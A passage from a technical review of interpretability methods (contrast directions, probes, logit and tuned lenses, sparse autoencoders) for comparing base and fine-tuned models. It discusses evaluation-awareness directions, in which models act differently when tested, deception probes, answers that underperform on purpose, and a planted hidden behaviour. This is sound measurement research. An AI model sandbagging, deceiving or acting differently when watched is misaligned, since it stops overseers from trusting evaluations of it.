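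The score is based on the AUC, the probability that a direction ranks a random testing item above a random deployment item, where 0.5 is what guessing would give. Noël measured how far the AUC was from 0.5 at every layer and kept the largest distance, as earlier studies of evaluation awareness had done. Those studies used the score to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

The table shows the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5 under three of the pairs. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch a monitored trial.

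| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production endpoint that serves an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size under the first framing but shrinks under the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two published studies disagree about the sign, and both results fall within that range.

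A correlation over four points is normally too noisy to mean much. To check this, Noël split the 400 items into random halves twenty times and recomputed each trend on each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller number of items, so a pair of framings produces much the same trend on fresh items. That does not show that the pair would produce the same trend on other models. On six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo 2, the correlations again took both signs, but 67% were positive on Qwen3 and 83% on OLMo 2, so the sign varied less than on Qwen2.5.

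Different pairs of framings also give different directions. Across ten instruction-tuned models from four families, two directions computed from the same pair of framings, each on a different half of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of about 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. A single item was enough to recover a pair's direction at a cosine of 0.99, as expected when the item term cancels. Every direction therefore passes a split-half check, a common test of reliability, even though it depends heavily on the experimenter's phrasing.

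A cosine of 0.37 is still far above chance in a space of this size. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part that all the framings share, 40% to the choice of evaluation framing and 32% to the choice of deployment framing. The shared part might represent being tested, or it might reflect what all test announcements have in common, such as talk of monitoring and scores.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

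The 36 pairs, four models and several batches of items form a large table of scores. Generalizability theory, a method for measurements that depend on how the experimenter chose to measure, splits the variance in this table into parts. Some parts come from the average differences between models, between framings and between batches of items. The rest come from interactions, such as a model-by-framing interaction, in which one model scores higher than another under one framing and lower under a different one.

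For the four Qwen2.5 models, the average difference between models was 0.8% of the total variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and items, so adding items hardly helps. The formula for reliability, the share of the differences between reported scores that reflects real differences between models, shows why:

reliability = M / (M + MF/k + MI/n + R/(k × n))

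M is the variance between models, MF the model-by-framing interaction, MI the model-by-item interaction and R the remainder. The researcher chooses k, the number of framing pairs, and n, the number of batches of items. With invented values of M = 2, MF = 18, MI = 1 and R = 0, one framing pair and one batch give a reliability of 2/21, or about 0.095. Unlimited items with the same framing pair would remove the MI term but raise the reliability only to 2/20, or 0.10. Eighteen framing pairs with one batch give 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50.

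With Noël's measured values, one framing pair gives a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021 and unlimited framings to 0.541, still below the conventional target of 0.80. Noël's recommendation of about nine framing pairs assumes instead that the models really differ as much as their published scores imply. OLMo 2, where the measured difference between models was larger, needed ten. An analysis that counts the two sides of the contrast separately requires 56 evaluation framings, so nine is better read as a minimum.

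In a second breakdown of the variance, Noël added a fourth source, the choice among 12 ways of carrying out the published procedure that all fit its written description. The 12 versions differed in which layers count towards the maximum, whether to drop the start-of-sequence token and whitespace tokens, whether to truncate long prompts, and which newline character the prompt file uses. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. During the project, a spreadsheet file changed the line endings, which made the tokenizer split the text differently and flipped the sign of a headline result.

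These percentages are specific to Noël's grid. More varied framings would raise the framing share, and more varied models would raise the model share, which was 3.2% on Qwen3 and 13.1% on OLMo 2. But in all three model families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than both the interaction between model and items and the model's own share.

Independent work on another concept, deception, supports this. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts the model stated, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%.

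### What a meaningless direction scores

A score also needs a comparison point, and 0.5 is the wrong one for a maximum over layers. Noël's control is a direction with no content. Suppose a study computes its direction as the average of differences aᵢ − bᵢ over pairs of prompts. The control multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging:

d = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ = +1 or −1

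This control keeps the prompts, the token handling and the choice of layers the same, but the "testing" prompts no longer fall consistently on one side of the comparison. The idea comes from control tasks for trained probes, which shuffle the labels for the same purpose. Noël applied it to an earlier study's released prompts, with four models and two ways of rendering the prompts. The meaningless direction's score was between 70% and 116% of the published score, and was higher in two of the eight cases.

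Even a random direction can score well on this measure, for two reasons. First, the score is the maximum over 24 to 36 layers, and a random direction will separate the items somewhat at one of them. Because the score uses the distance from 0.5, a direction that separates the classes in the wrong order also gets a good score. Second, the two classes differ in format. The testing class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment class of real user requests, and a classifier that sees only which words occur separates them with an AUC of 0.993. Any direction that responds to format will score well on these items. In Noël's own tests on evaluation awareness and refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept beat the control by two standard deviations. Models may still represent being tested, but this score is weak evidence for it.

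Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed the same confound in a probe's training data. The probe, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to separate benchmark questions from chat requests of matched length. Another model then rewrote the chat requests as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options, and the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. It labelled about 0% as evaluation when the rewrite changed only the tone, to formal academic prose, so the probe was responding to layout.

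Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of context and format, which cut the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%. That is the right design, but the result may overstate how well it works. The test items came from the same four collections as the training items, so the probe could have learned to recognise the collections instead of the context.

### Control prompts of equal length

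In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested how the prompt text around a statement affects a truth direction, which they took from the weights of a probe that separates true from false statements. The model read either a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", or a statement with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the two formats gave nearly perpendicular directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Differently worded instructions to judge a statement gave very similar directions.

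The question also changed how well probes generalised. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts when the model read bare statements, but its mean AUC on those facts was 0.96 when the prompt included the instruction.

Any extra words might have these effects, so Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with other text of the same token length. One control began "Green table running bright." and the other "Read the following sentence." With both, the truth direction had a low cosine with the bare-statement direction in most layers, though not as low as with a real instruction. Generalisation, however, stayed much as it was for bare statements. A low cosine between two truth directions is therefore poor evidence that the model represents truth differently, because a nonsense sentence produces one too. The change in generalisation is better evidence, because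 neither control produced it.

The probe reads the last token, which is a period in the bare statement and a colon in the instructed prompt. Replacing the colon with a period made almost no difference. Removing the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the bare-statement one, even with the question still in place, which suggests that much of the shift arises at the tokens after the statement. The two equal-length controls kept "Answer:" at the end, so their shift may come more from that word than from the odd sentence at the start. A control with a nonsense prefix and nothing after the statement would have separated the two effects.

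### From tuned models to base and tuned pairs

These experiments on wording used only instruction-tuned models and never compared a base model with its tuned version, so applying their results to such a comparison requires inference.

Using the same framing for both models removes the framing as a direct cause of the difference between them, just as matching the template does for the template, but the framing can still affect each model differently. If changing the framing reorders four sizes of Qwen2.5, it may also reorder a base model and its tuned version. A study with one framing could then report that fine-tuning strengthened a direction when another framing would give the opposite result.

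The interaction between framing and model could be smaller for a base model and its tuned version than for a 3B and a 7B model, because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. It could also be larger, because the tuned model has learned to act on sentences such as "you are an agent working through a job", while the base model has no consistent interpretation of "you". *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* dropped the phrase "I believe" from its prompts for the same reason. Finding out which effect is larger requires running several framings on both models, which takes little compute.

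The cosines suggest a way to judge how far training moves a direction. Suppose that a base model and its tuned version, tested with the same framing, give directions with a cosine of 0.6. That is well below the 0.9995 that fresh items produce, so the choice of items does not explain the difference. But it is above the 0.37 that a new framing produces within one model, so training would have moved the direction less than rewording does. Without the rewording comparison, calling 0.6 a large change would be hard to defend. A study needs to measure both reference values on its own pair of models, since Noël's come from other models.

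### Where in the prompt to read

The meaning of a contrast direction can also change with the token at which researchers read it.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two positions in three tuned models: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template that follows it. To separate harmfulness from refusal, it used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model refused at the end of the template. Without the tokens between the two positions, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%.

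The same subtraction, harmful minus harmless, thus gives something like a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. A study that reads the base model at the end of a raw request and the tuned model at the end of its template would be comparing these two directions, and might conclude that training had turned one into the other.

Reading both models at the template's last token is also a problem because the base model may never have seen that token in training. In the *Laguna* models, the embeddings of the chat markers (the vectors that the model looks up for these tokens) start as random numbers and do not change during pretraining, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The base model Nemotron-LD-8B-Base has embeddings of exactly zero for the markers that open and close a turn. It cannot detect where the user's turn ends, and it repeatedly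 writes the role labels as plain text, according to *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026). An activation at such a token still depends on the words before it, but pretraining did not train the model to collect information there.

Whether a special token is untrained varies between models and is worth checking each time. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models barely saw in training, found that some special tokens expected to be untrained had appeared in the training text, probably in code and in guides about language models.

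In tuned models, the end-of-turn token can hold a lot of information. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) predicted which tasks two models prefer from the activation at this token. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Swapping activations between prompts showed that the token also causally affects the choice. If a base model did worse on the same probe, it might have weaker preferences, or it might hold the same information at other tokens, since post-training could teach a model to gather information at turn boundaries. Averaging activations over the whole prompt in both models is a partial test, because it does not depend on the boundary token alone.

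Averaging changes the measurement too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three ways to get one score per text in three tuned models, which they ran without a chat template:

| | AUC, last token | Change with the average over tokens | Change with the highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of an answer | 0.957 to 0.969 | −0.016 to −0.007 | −0.101 to −0.051 |
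| Sentiment of a review | 0.968 to 0.983 | +0.006 to +0.015 | −0.078 to −0.043 |

The gains from averaging on sentiment were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm there because sentiment is spread over the whole review. The losses in the last column arise partly because they estimated the direction from last tokens but used it to score every token. A direction estimated from all tokens might do better, but they did not test one.

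Pooling matters much more when the format of the text changes between training and testing. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a deception probe was trained on role-playing dialogues and then used to rank 912 answers from a different setting, where the deceptive answers underperformed on purpose. Each answer was tested in its original form and as a fixed sentence with the same final choice. The fixed sentence raised the AUC from 0.22 to 0.43 when the probe used the average over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 when the probe used the last four tokens. The two changes differed by 0.40 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.45). The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning in the original answers, so format alone may not explain the difference, and the final test used only one model.

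Natarajan and colleagues found almost the opposite. The choice of response tokens, which ranged from the first five tokens to the template tokens alone, explained 0.6% of the variance in AUC on Gemma and 0.3% on Llama. Both results can be right because this share of variance reflects an average effect. In the pooling test, changing the format moved the AUC by +0.207 under one rule and −0.192 under the other, so the average effect was below 0.01 and would look negligible in an analysis of averages. The effects of token choice could cancel out in the same way, although the 23.6% of the variance that no factor explained on Gemma limits how large those effects can be.

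Token choice can also determine what a probe learns. Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens of each response, so the probe's input is, for example, "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes the sentence true or false. With the full sentence, the probe could learn to detect whether the statement was false instead of whether the instructions told the model to deceive.

### Decisions to make before measuring

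A researcher who compares a base and a tuned model should write the framings before looking at any scores, about ten on each side of the contrast if possible, and run both models on all of them. The report should give the difference between tuned and base for every pair of framings, because an average alone would hide a sign that flips between pairs. Each score should appear next to its content-free control, computed separately for the base and the tuned model, because training may change how well a meaningless direction separates the items. If the scaffold contains an instruction, a control of equal length with the same ending shows how much of the effect comes from the presence of extra words, whatever they say.

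Researchers must also fix the reading position and the rule for choosing layers in advance. Reading both the last token of the item, which exists in every format, and the last token of the prompt is safer than reading only one. If the prompt ends in a chat marker, the researcher should check whether the base model's embedding for that marker looks trained. For layers, Noël at first recommended leaving out the first and last, but withdrew the rule after testing it on new framings and finding that its effect could be positive or negative.

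None of this takes much computing. Noël's main results, on ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Publishing the exact prompt files matters as much as publishing the scores. A one-line check that the task text is byte-identical in every condition catches the newline problem before it affects the results.

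## Reading predictions from middle layers: the logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe tests an activation for one property that the researcher chose beforehand. A lens instead turns the activation into a full next-token prediction, as if the model had stopped computing at that layer. Researchers use lenses to compare the layers at which a base model and its fine-tuned version reach their final predictions. The result depends partly on which lens they use, even when both models receive the same tokens.

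### Two ways to decode a layer

At the top of the network, a model rescales its final residual-stream vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to the vector after any earlier layer ℓ:

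p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, introduced, adds a step before the normalisation. Each layer gets its own affine map, a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The map starts out as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is just the logit lens. Training then adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the lens's prediction close to the model's own final prediction on ordinary text. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all tokens v:

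KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Swapping p and q usually gives a different number.

### Why the plain lens misreads early layers

Using the logit lens at layer ℓ amounts to setting the output of every later layer to zero. The average of those outputs is often far from zero, and a model can come to rely on it as a fixed offset. The constant b_ℓ makes up for this missing average, while the matrix A_ℓ corrects for differences in the directions that layers use to store information. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to store information along the directions that W_U expects. Earlier layers can store a concept along any direction that later layers can still use.

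The logit lens's errors can be large. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. At most layers the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits, so the lens consistently gave some tokens more probability than the final predictions did, and others less. The same measure gives only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

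The tuned lens is much less biased, but it has errors of its own. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the logit lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly outside the thousand most frequent, while the tuned lens's are mostly very common. The paper tested whether the tuned lens artificially inflates common tokens and concluded that it does not. A result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on that conclusion. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the matrix part of the tuned lens had almost no effect, and without the constant b_ℓ the two lenses gave nearly the same predictions. The constant is the same for every input, so whatever the tuned lens gained at those depths could not come from the prompt.

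The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final prediction, so in middle layers it tends to show the final answer instead of intermediate steps. On a question the model answers by first working out "Mars" and then "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the network's depth onward. The tuned lens therefore tends to make a model look as if it settles on an answer early, and the logit lens tends to have the opposite effect.

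### When fine-tuning moves the activations and not the content

Fine-tuning can change how well a lens fits, so either bias may differ between the two models and distort a before-and-after comparison.

In a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", and no normalisation, a middle layer of the base model gives the vector (2, 1). The logits are then 2 and 1, and the logit lens gives "yes" a probability of 0.73. Later layers change nothing, so the final prediction is the same. If fine-tuning adds (0, 2) to the middle-layer vector on every input and a later layer subtracts it again, the middle vector becomes (2, 3) and the lens gives "yes" a probability of only 0.27, while the final probability is still 0.73. The fine-tuned model appears to switch from "no" to "yes" in its late layers, and the KL divergence between its middle-layer and final predictions is 0.46 nats, compared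 with zero in the base model. But the shift is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input, and a probe with an adjusted threshold would work as well as before.

Large shared shifts of this kind are common after fine-tuning, as Nakamura showed for harmful requests using centred and uncentred ranks. Whether such a shift changes the prediction read through a lens depends on how the shift lines up with W_U, which fine-tuning can also alter.

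A tuned lens fitted on the fine-tuned model would learn b = (0, −2) and remove the discrepancy. A lens fitted on the base model and reused on the fine-tuned one would leave all 0.46 nats in place. With one lens for both models, a poor fit to the fine-tuned model looks like an effect of fine-tuning. With a separate lens for each model, the lenses can absorb part of the change from fine-tuning, and one may fit better than the other.

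Belrose and colleagues tested whether a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also works on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They combined the maps trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's own output matrix and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On RedPajama, a copy of LLaMA's pretraining mix, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final predictions than the Vicuna lens. On a collection of chat conversations, they found no significant difference. They conclude that fine-tuning barely affects the representations a tuned lens uses.

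That is more reassuring for getting a rough picture than for measuring a small change. At about four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is roughly 0.8 nats per token, as large as some of the differences researchers report between base and tuned models. The figure is a worst case and may come from an early layer, where few studies look for effects. The result on conversations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both lenses were trained only on RedPajama. Neither was fitted to chat, and two equally poor fits would also show no difference.

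*Silent Dissent* (2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer kind of lens, while testing whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. On a Gemma model, the effect was weaker with a lens fitted on the base version than with one refitted on the tuned version, but still positive (0.105, 95% interval 0.065 to 0.150).

The text used to fit a lens also affects its results. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used 100 million tokens of web text. A lens fitted on running text has not been trained on chat markers, but it is then used to decode activations at those tokens in the tuned model. Fitting both lenses on the same mixture of plain and templated text, then applying each lens to each model, would show how much of a difference comes from the lens and how much from the model. This takes little compute, since Belrose and colleagues could train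 a full set of maps in under an hour on one eight-GPU machine.

### The convergence gap

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, made the most thorough attempt to measure how post-training changes the depth at which a model settles. The study covers six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models: DeepSeek-V2-Lite and five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. At each layer and token, Zhou decodes a prediction with a lens and computes its divergence from the same model's final prediction:

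gap at layer ℓ = KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_L)

Here p_L is the output of the last layer. Each model's predictions are compared with its own final prediction, so the two models need not agree on the answer. The main comparison gives each model its usual format. In all six pairs, the tuned model's predictions stayed further from its final prediction until later in the network.

A tuned model could have a larger gap just because its final predictions are more confident. Suppose a middle layer in both models gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the base model's final probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is 0.09 nats. If the tuned model's are 0.95 and 0.05, the gap is 0.83 nats, although the middle layers are the same. Tuned models tend to be more confident in their final predictions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions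 and found that wrong answers with a probability of 0.95 or more were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training.

Zhou therefore matched tokens from the two models on the final prediction's top-token probability, its entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) and the margin between its top two tokens. At least 79.6% of the tokens had a match. The tuned model's late-layer gap was still larger, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens (95% interval 0.356 to 0.493) and by 0.762 nats with the tuned lens (0.709 to 0.814).

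The effect is thus 1.8 times as large with the tuned lens, and the intervals are far apart. The intervals measure how much the result varies between samples of text, not which lens is right. The paper does not explain the disagreement. The tuned lens may fit the base model's late layers better than the fine-tuned model's, particularly on templated text, which would widen the difference. Alternatively, the logit lens may add error to its readings of both models and so hide part of a real difference. Also, the tuned lens is usually trained to minimise KL(p_L ‖ p_ℓ), where p_L is the final prediction, but Zhou measures KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_L), which the lens is not optimised for.

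Two further checks run both models on the same tokens and don't use the final prediction. The first adds up how much the decoded prediction still changes from each layer to the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The tuned models scored 0.052 higher. The second counts how often the top token still changes in the layers above, and the tuned models had 0.203 more changes. Final confidence alone can't explain either result. But both checks need a lens to decode each layer, so a lens that fits the tuned model worse could make its predictions look less stable here too.

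### The template replay

The models' inputs still differed in format. They also differed in text, because each model had been continuing its own output. Zhou addressed both differences in four of the pairs by replaying the same text through both models. The tuned model first wrote one continuation per prompt under its chat template. Zhou then fed those tokens through the base model on raw text, the tuned model with the template, and the tuned model without it. Zhou repeated this with continuations that the base model had written. The table gives the differences in late-layer gap, in nats.

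| Who wrote the text | Final predictions matched | Tuned with template − base | Tuned without template − base | Tuned with − without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | no | +1.181 | +0.549 | +0.632 |
| Tuned model | yes | +0.548 | +0.202 | +0.357 |
| Base model | no | +0.610 | +0.429 | +0.181 |
| Base model | yes | +0.025 | +0.012 | −0.106 |

On text by the tuned model, the template accounted for 0.632 of the 1.181 nats, slightly more than half. (In the matched rows, the last column does not exactly equal the difference between the other two because each comparison matches its own set of tokens.) Zhou did not run the base model with the template, so we don't know how much of the 0.632 an untuned model would also show. Zhou calls the raw format out of distribution for a tuned model and treats the templated figure as the main one, but the effect of training, measured on raw text,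 is 0.549 nats.

The bottom row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. In that row, which uses text by the base model with final predictions matched, the effect almost vanishes and all three intervals include zero. The interval for the tuned model with its template runs from −0.183 to +0.233. Zhou discounts this row because the matching missed the study's own standard of balance. That is fair, since the row can't show that there is no effect, but it also can't count as support for one. The unmatched base-text results, with intervals as wide as 0.135 to 1.079, are weak evidence of the effect's size.

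Tuned models seem to settle on their predictions in later layers. The gap has the same sign with both lenses, in the checks that don't use a final prediction, and with the template removed. When Zhou swapped late layers between the two models, the gap moved in the expected direction, while random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But estimates of the late gap that differ only in lens, format, text and matching range from near zero to 1.18 nats, so "instruction tuning adds 0.76 nats" would describe the result of only one measurement setup.

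Huang and colleagues report an apparently contradictory result. Using only the logit lens, they examined answers that a model gave with at least 0.95 probability and looked for the layer from which the top token no longer changes. This layer was at 85% of the depth or later in every model family, for both correct and incorrect answers, and they conclude that no early commitment occurs. The two measurements can both be right, because the top token can become fixed at the same layer in two models while the probabilities still change more in one of them.

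Huang and colleagues' conclusion about early commitment is less well supported. In the first 80% or so of the layers, the lens's top token matched the final one less than 25% of the time, but a lens that can't decode those layers would give the same result. They prefer the logit lens because a trained lens could introduce its own artifacts, and the tendency to jump ahead is one example. Running both lenses on the same answers would show whether the 85% figure depends on the choice of lens.

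### Questions that survive a change of lens

Several studies swapped one lens for the other and found that little changed. Most of them asked questions with only a few possible answers.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has already reached its answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. The paper counts a model as committed when the lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the logit lens and the tuned lens gave the same verdict at least 99.2% of the time. However, an error in the lens changes the verdict only if it moves the probability across 0.3. If one lens gives 0.35 and the other gives 0.90, they count as agreeing, even though they would be far apart in KL divergence.

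*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. It tested both lenses on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, checking whether the correct answer appeared among each lens's top ten tokens. The tuned lens did slightly worse than the logit lens on five of the six models and no differently on base Gemma. Neither lens could translate the function vectors into the right answers, but both lenses are nearly linear, and the paper notes that a nonlinear decoder might still find the answer.

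Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, come closer to a before-and-after comparison. They trained models to write reasoning that agrees with their internal computation, and report that the improvement held across measuring tools, including linear probes and a tuned lens. Again, the direction of the change carried over between tools.

*LatentLens* (2026) shows that the choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens can change how interpretability appears to vary with depth, even when it barely affects the overall conclusion. The paper measures how often a lens gives interpretable words for the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. On one model, the rate was 7.1% for the logit lens, 8.9% for the tuned lens and 62.3% for the paper's own method. On the model where the logit lens worked best, the tuned lens was better in early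 layers but 31 to 44 points worse in layers 24 to 31.

The choice of lens tends to matter most for questions about depth. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used each lens to predict the best layer at which to add a steering vector (a vector that pushes the model toward a chosen output) in Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens found or nearly found the best layer for four of five kinds of task, and the tuned lens did so for one. On analogies, the tuned lens missed by three layers, and steering at the layer it chose had 8% of the effect of steering at the best layer. The tuned lens predicted less well despite its lower bias, probably because later layers carry the steering vector to the output largely unchanged, which is close to what the logit lens assumes.

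### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a third lens, the Jacobian lens, in 2026. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that gives the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. The other two lenses show predictions for the next token, while this one shows the words that an activation makes more likely at any later point. On the "Mars" question, it gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens gave only word fragments in the lower layers. The outputs of all three lenses agree in the last few layers.

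Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (*MicroLens*, 2026) found that on Gemma-3-4B-it the Jacobian lens shows a correct answer a layer or two earlier than the logit lens. The two lenses' directions for the same word had a cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.79 at layer 33 of 34. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the weight changes of models with a planted hidden behaviour, and in 10 of 12 settings the Jacobian lens ranked the word that reveals the behaviour higher within a typical layer. It rarely helped once they combined all layers, because it also ranked the same unrelated words higher in many layers.

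Gurnee and colleagues' lens would be a poor choice for Zhou's measurement. Through most of Sonnet 4.5, its readings are further from the model's final prediction than even the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they built the lens to show intermediate steps. A convergence gap computed with it would be large in any model, fine-tuned or not.

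## Comparing sparse features before and after fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's middle-layer activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as Python code or a request for harmful instructions, so comparing two models feature by feature can show what changed as well as how much. But a feature can look new or altered just because of how researchers trained the dictionary. In the best-studied case, most of the features labelled as new also existed in the base model.

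### How a dictionary describes an activation

The encoder half of an SAE computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder half adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths:

z = act(W_enc · (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the residual-stream vector, z is the list of strengths and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constant vectors b so that ĥ comes close to h while only a few features are active. SAEs limit the number of active features in different ways. Some add an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the strengths, to the training loss. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trains TopK SAEs with 65,536 features, of which 100 are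 active for each token.

Two SAEs trained separately number their features in arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. Researchers get around this in four ways:

| Method | Trained on | Sign that fine-tuning changed a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary | the starting model only | its strength differs between the models |
| Pooled dictionary | all checkpoints together | its average strength drifts from one checkpoint to the next |
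| Crosscoder | both models at once | its direction is much longer in one model than in the other |
| Difference SAE | the activation difference δ | it is active at all |

A fixed dictionary can't reveal new features, because it has no feature for a concept that the starting model lacked. A difference SAE, however, can't show that a feature stayed the same.

### Two cosines for the same activations

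Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used a fixed dictionary. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model, on four separate tasks: sentence inference (MultiNLI), grade-school math (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and tool calls. The starting model is already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls it the base model, so the results describe a further round of tuning and not the step from a base model to a chat model. Chopra recorded activations on held-out examples before and after training and encoded both sets with Google's published SAEs for the starting model. The cosines at the end of training, with the largest dictionary (262,144 features), were:

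| | Raw, layer 7 | SAE, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for MultiNLI at layer 22 instead of 0.557. Chopra does not explain the difference, which may come from a different dictionary size. He concludes that meaning changes substantially even though the raw activations remain stable.

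Raw cosine similarity hides change when vectors share a large component. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because they share a large first entry, but their remaining parts, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are at a right angle. Real activations also have a large shared component, which keeps raw cosines high whatever happens to the rest. Even at face value, a cosine of 0.96 is not a small change, since the difference between two vectors of equal length is then 28% as long as either one.

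The SAE cosine can also exaggerate change, because thresholds can turn small shifts into large ones. Suppose four features each have a threshold of 2 and pre-threshold values of (2.1, 2.1, 1.9, 1.9). Fine-tuning moves each value by 0.2, to (1.9, 1.9, 2.1, 2.1). The cosine between these two lists is 0.995. After thresholding, they become (2.1, 2.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2.1, 2.1), whose cosine is 0. The dictionary's thresholds were also fit to the original model, so a uniform shift in the fine-tuned model's activations can push many features across them at once.

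Part of the gap between the two cosines may be a legitimate correction. The SAE subtracts its constant vector b_dec before encoding, which can remove some of what all activations share. If b_dec were (10, 0, 0) in the first example, the SAE would encode only the parts that turned by 90 degrees. The paper does not separate this effect from that of the thresholds. Computing the raw cosines after subtracting the average activation would separate them.

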